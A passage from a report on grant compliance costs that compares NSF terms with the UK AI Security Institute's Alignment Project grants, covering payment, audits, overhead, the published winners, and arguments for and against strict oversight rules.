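The equivalent at NSF is 622 hours. The UK figure depends on guesses about how long its two stages take, but even if both took 50% longer, it would be only about 500 hours.

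#### Running the grant

The British rules are substantial once a group wins funding. DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, has a standard agreement for the projects it funds, though other backers of the Alignment Project may use different terms. The table compares DSIT's terms with those of an ordinary NSF grant to the hypothetical nonprofit.

| Term | NSF grant | Alignment Project grant from DSIT |
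|---|---|---|
| Payment | Normally in advance, if the group's cash procedures and accounts are adequate | Monthly in arrears, with exceptions |
| Performance reports | Usually between one and four a year | Monthly |
| Independent audit | If the group spends $1 million or more of federal money in a year | Yearly assurance about the grant, with audited accounts |
| Keeping records | Three years after the final financial report | Seven years |

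A group that left the federal system for DSIT funding would still face audits and cash-flow problems. DSIT pays within 30 days of approving a claim, and the group must already have paid for the work. The hypothetical group would therefore need to finance roughly ten weeks of spending, about the same as under an NSF award with monthly reimbursement. DSIT can also end a grant for convenience with 30 working days' notice.

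The overhead would also be about the same. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* lets a recipient either claim 20 per cent of its labour costs without further documents or calculate its actual overhead and submit the figures for review. On the example budget, 20 per cent of the $600,000 in labour costs is $120,000, compared with $123,000 under the US flat rate. The budget would need some changes, because the programme expects projects to last four to six months and excludes capital spending for long-term use. If the institute accepted the $60,000 server at all, the group would have to deduct its resale value, which could reduce the claim to as little as $20,000.

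#### Who won

Independent nonprofits can win these grants. One of the three projects described in the institute's announcement belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT lead the second project, and Stanford researchers who want to make AI training more predictable lead the third.

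Other published winners also have academic ties. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more projects involving Stanford professors. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects will each receive up to $165,000 a year. Two of the four researchers are fellows of Amii, a Canadian AI institute (Amii, 2026).

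Only one of these projects, LawZero's, is known to come from an independent safety nonprofit. The projects make up at most nine of the 60 winners and are a biased sample, because universities and research institutes publicise their own researchers' grants. LawZero is also an unusual newcomer, because Bengio is one of the best-known researchers in AI and is listed among the Alignment Project's advisers. LawZero's success shows that a nonprofit can get through the process, but it is weak evidence about an unknown group of six.

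#### Why the comparison is imperfect

The Alignment Project differs from NSF's programmes in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of compliance. It funds only alignment research, accepts applicants from many countries, offers help with proposals and can provide cloud computing from Amazon. If nonprofits had won half the grants, the subject or the help with proposals could explain it as easily as the shorter form. The fund also favours teams with experience and a track record, so established researchers still have an advantage.

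Some groups may have stayed away for reasons unrelated to paperwork. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the fund, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back it. An organisation that evaluates those companies' models might not want to depend on a fund they support, even if a government institute runs it.

A second round would have provided more evidence, and the UK AI Security Institute initially said that applications would open in the summer of 2026. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to run further academic grant programmes. For now, the most useful lesson is that a funder can make the first stage of the application very short and still require monthly reports and audited accounts from the few groups that win.

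### The case for the rules

Taxpayers can't choose which research projects to support, and they can't withdraw their money after a scandal. A private donor who doesn't ask for receipts risks only private money. If federal agencies were as relaxed, one well-publicised fraud by a small nonprofit could persuade Congress or an agency to exclude all small nonprofits from grants. Honest newcomers therefore benefit from some checks too.

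Agencies also have reason to watch newcomers more closely. Keating and colleagues reported a higher rate of adverse audit findings among them. This evidence is only suggestive, but an official who asks a first-time recipient for more documents may be responding to a real difference in risk. The extra scrutiny would still favour universities, but the cause would be the agency's reasonable caution.

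Some research suggests that oversight improves financial management. St.Clair cites a 2011 study by Calabrese, which found that public oversight leads nonprofits to switch from cash accounting to accrual accounting, which records a cost when the work takes place. However, Neely's 2011 study of California found that a 2004 law requiring larger charities to have audits and audit committees raised their accounting fees but had little effect on the quality of their financial reports.

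Carril's results on federal contracts are a more serious challenge to strict rules. Contracts under the full procurement rules performed worse after signing, on measures including delays, cost overruns and terminations. Carril's explanation is that most officials already want a good deal for the government, so rules that stop them from using their judgment do more harm than good. Using a model, Carril estimates that such officials handle more than 82 per cent of purchases. Strict rules prevent waste in the rest, but Carril concludes that the savings are modest compared with the compliance costs.

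Carril calculated from pre-2011 data that the best limit for simplified purchases would be $345,000. The limit is now $350,000, which is about the same in nominal dollars but much lower after adjusting for inflation. Carril also cites studies from Pakistan and Italy, where giving buyers more discretion led to better contracts even when it increased the risk of corruption, and one from Hungary, where it led to worse outcomes. The right amount of regulation seems to depend on how much a government can trust its buyers.

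The same may be true of grant recipients, but an agency knows less about a new nonprofit than about its own staff, so basic records are easier to defend than detailed controls over each purchase. Without time records, an auditor would struggle to tell whether two funders had paid for the same month of a researcher's work. For the hypothetical group, researchers' records and reports would cost an estimated $12,000, or a little over 1 per cent of the award. Rules on competitive quotes and advance approvals are closer to the procurement rules that Carril studied, and agencies could probably relax them for small recipients with less risk to public money.
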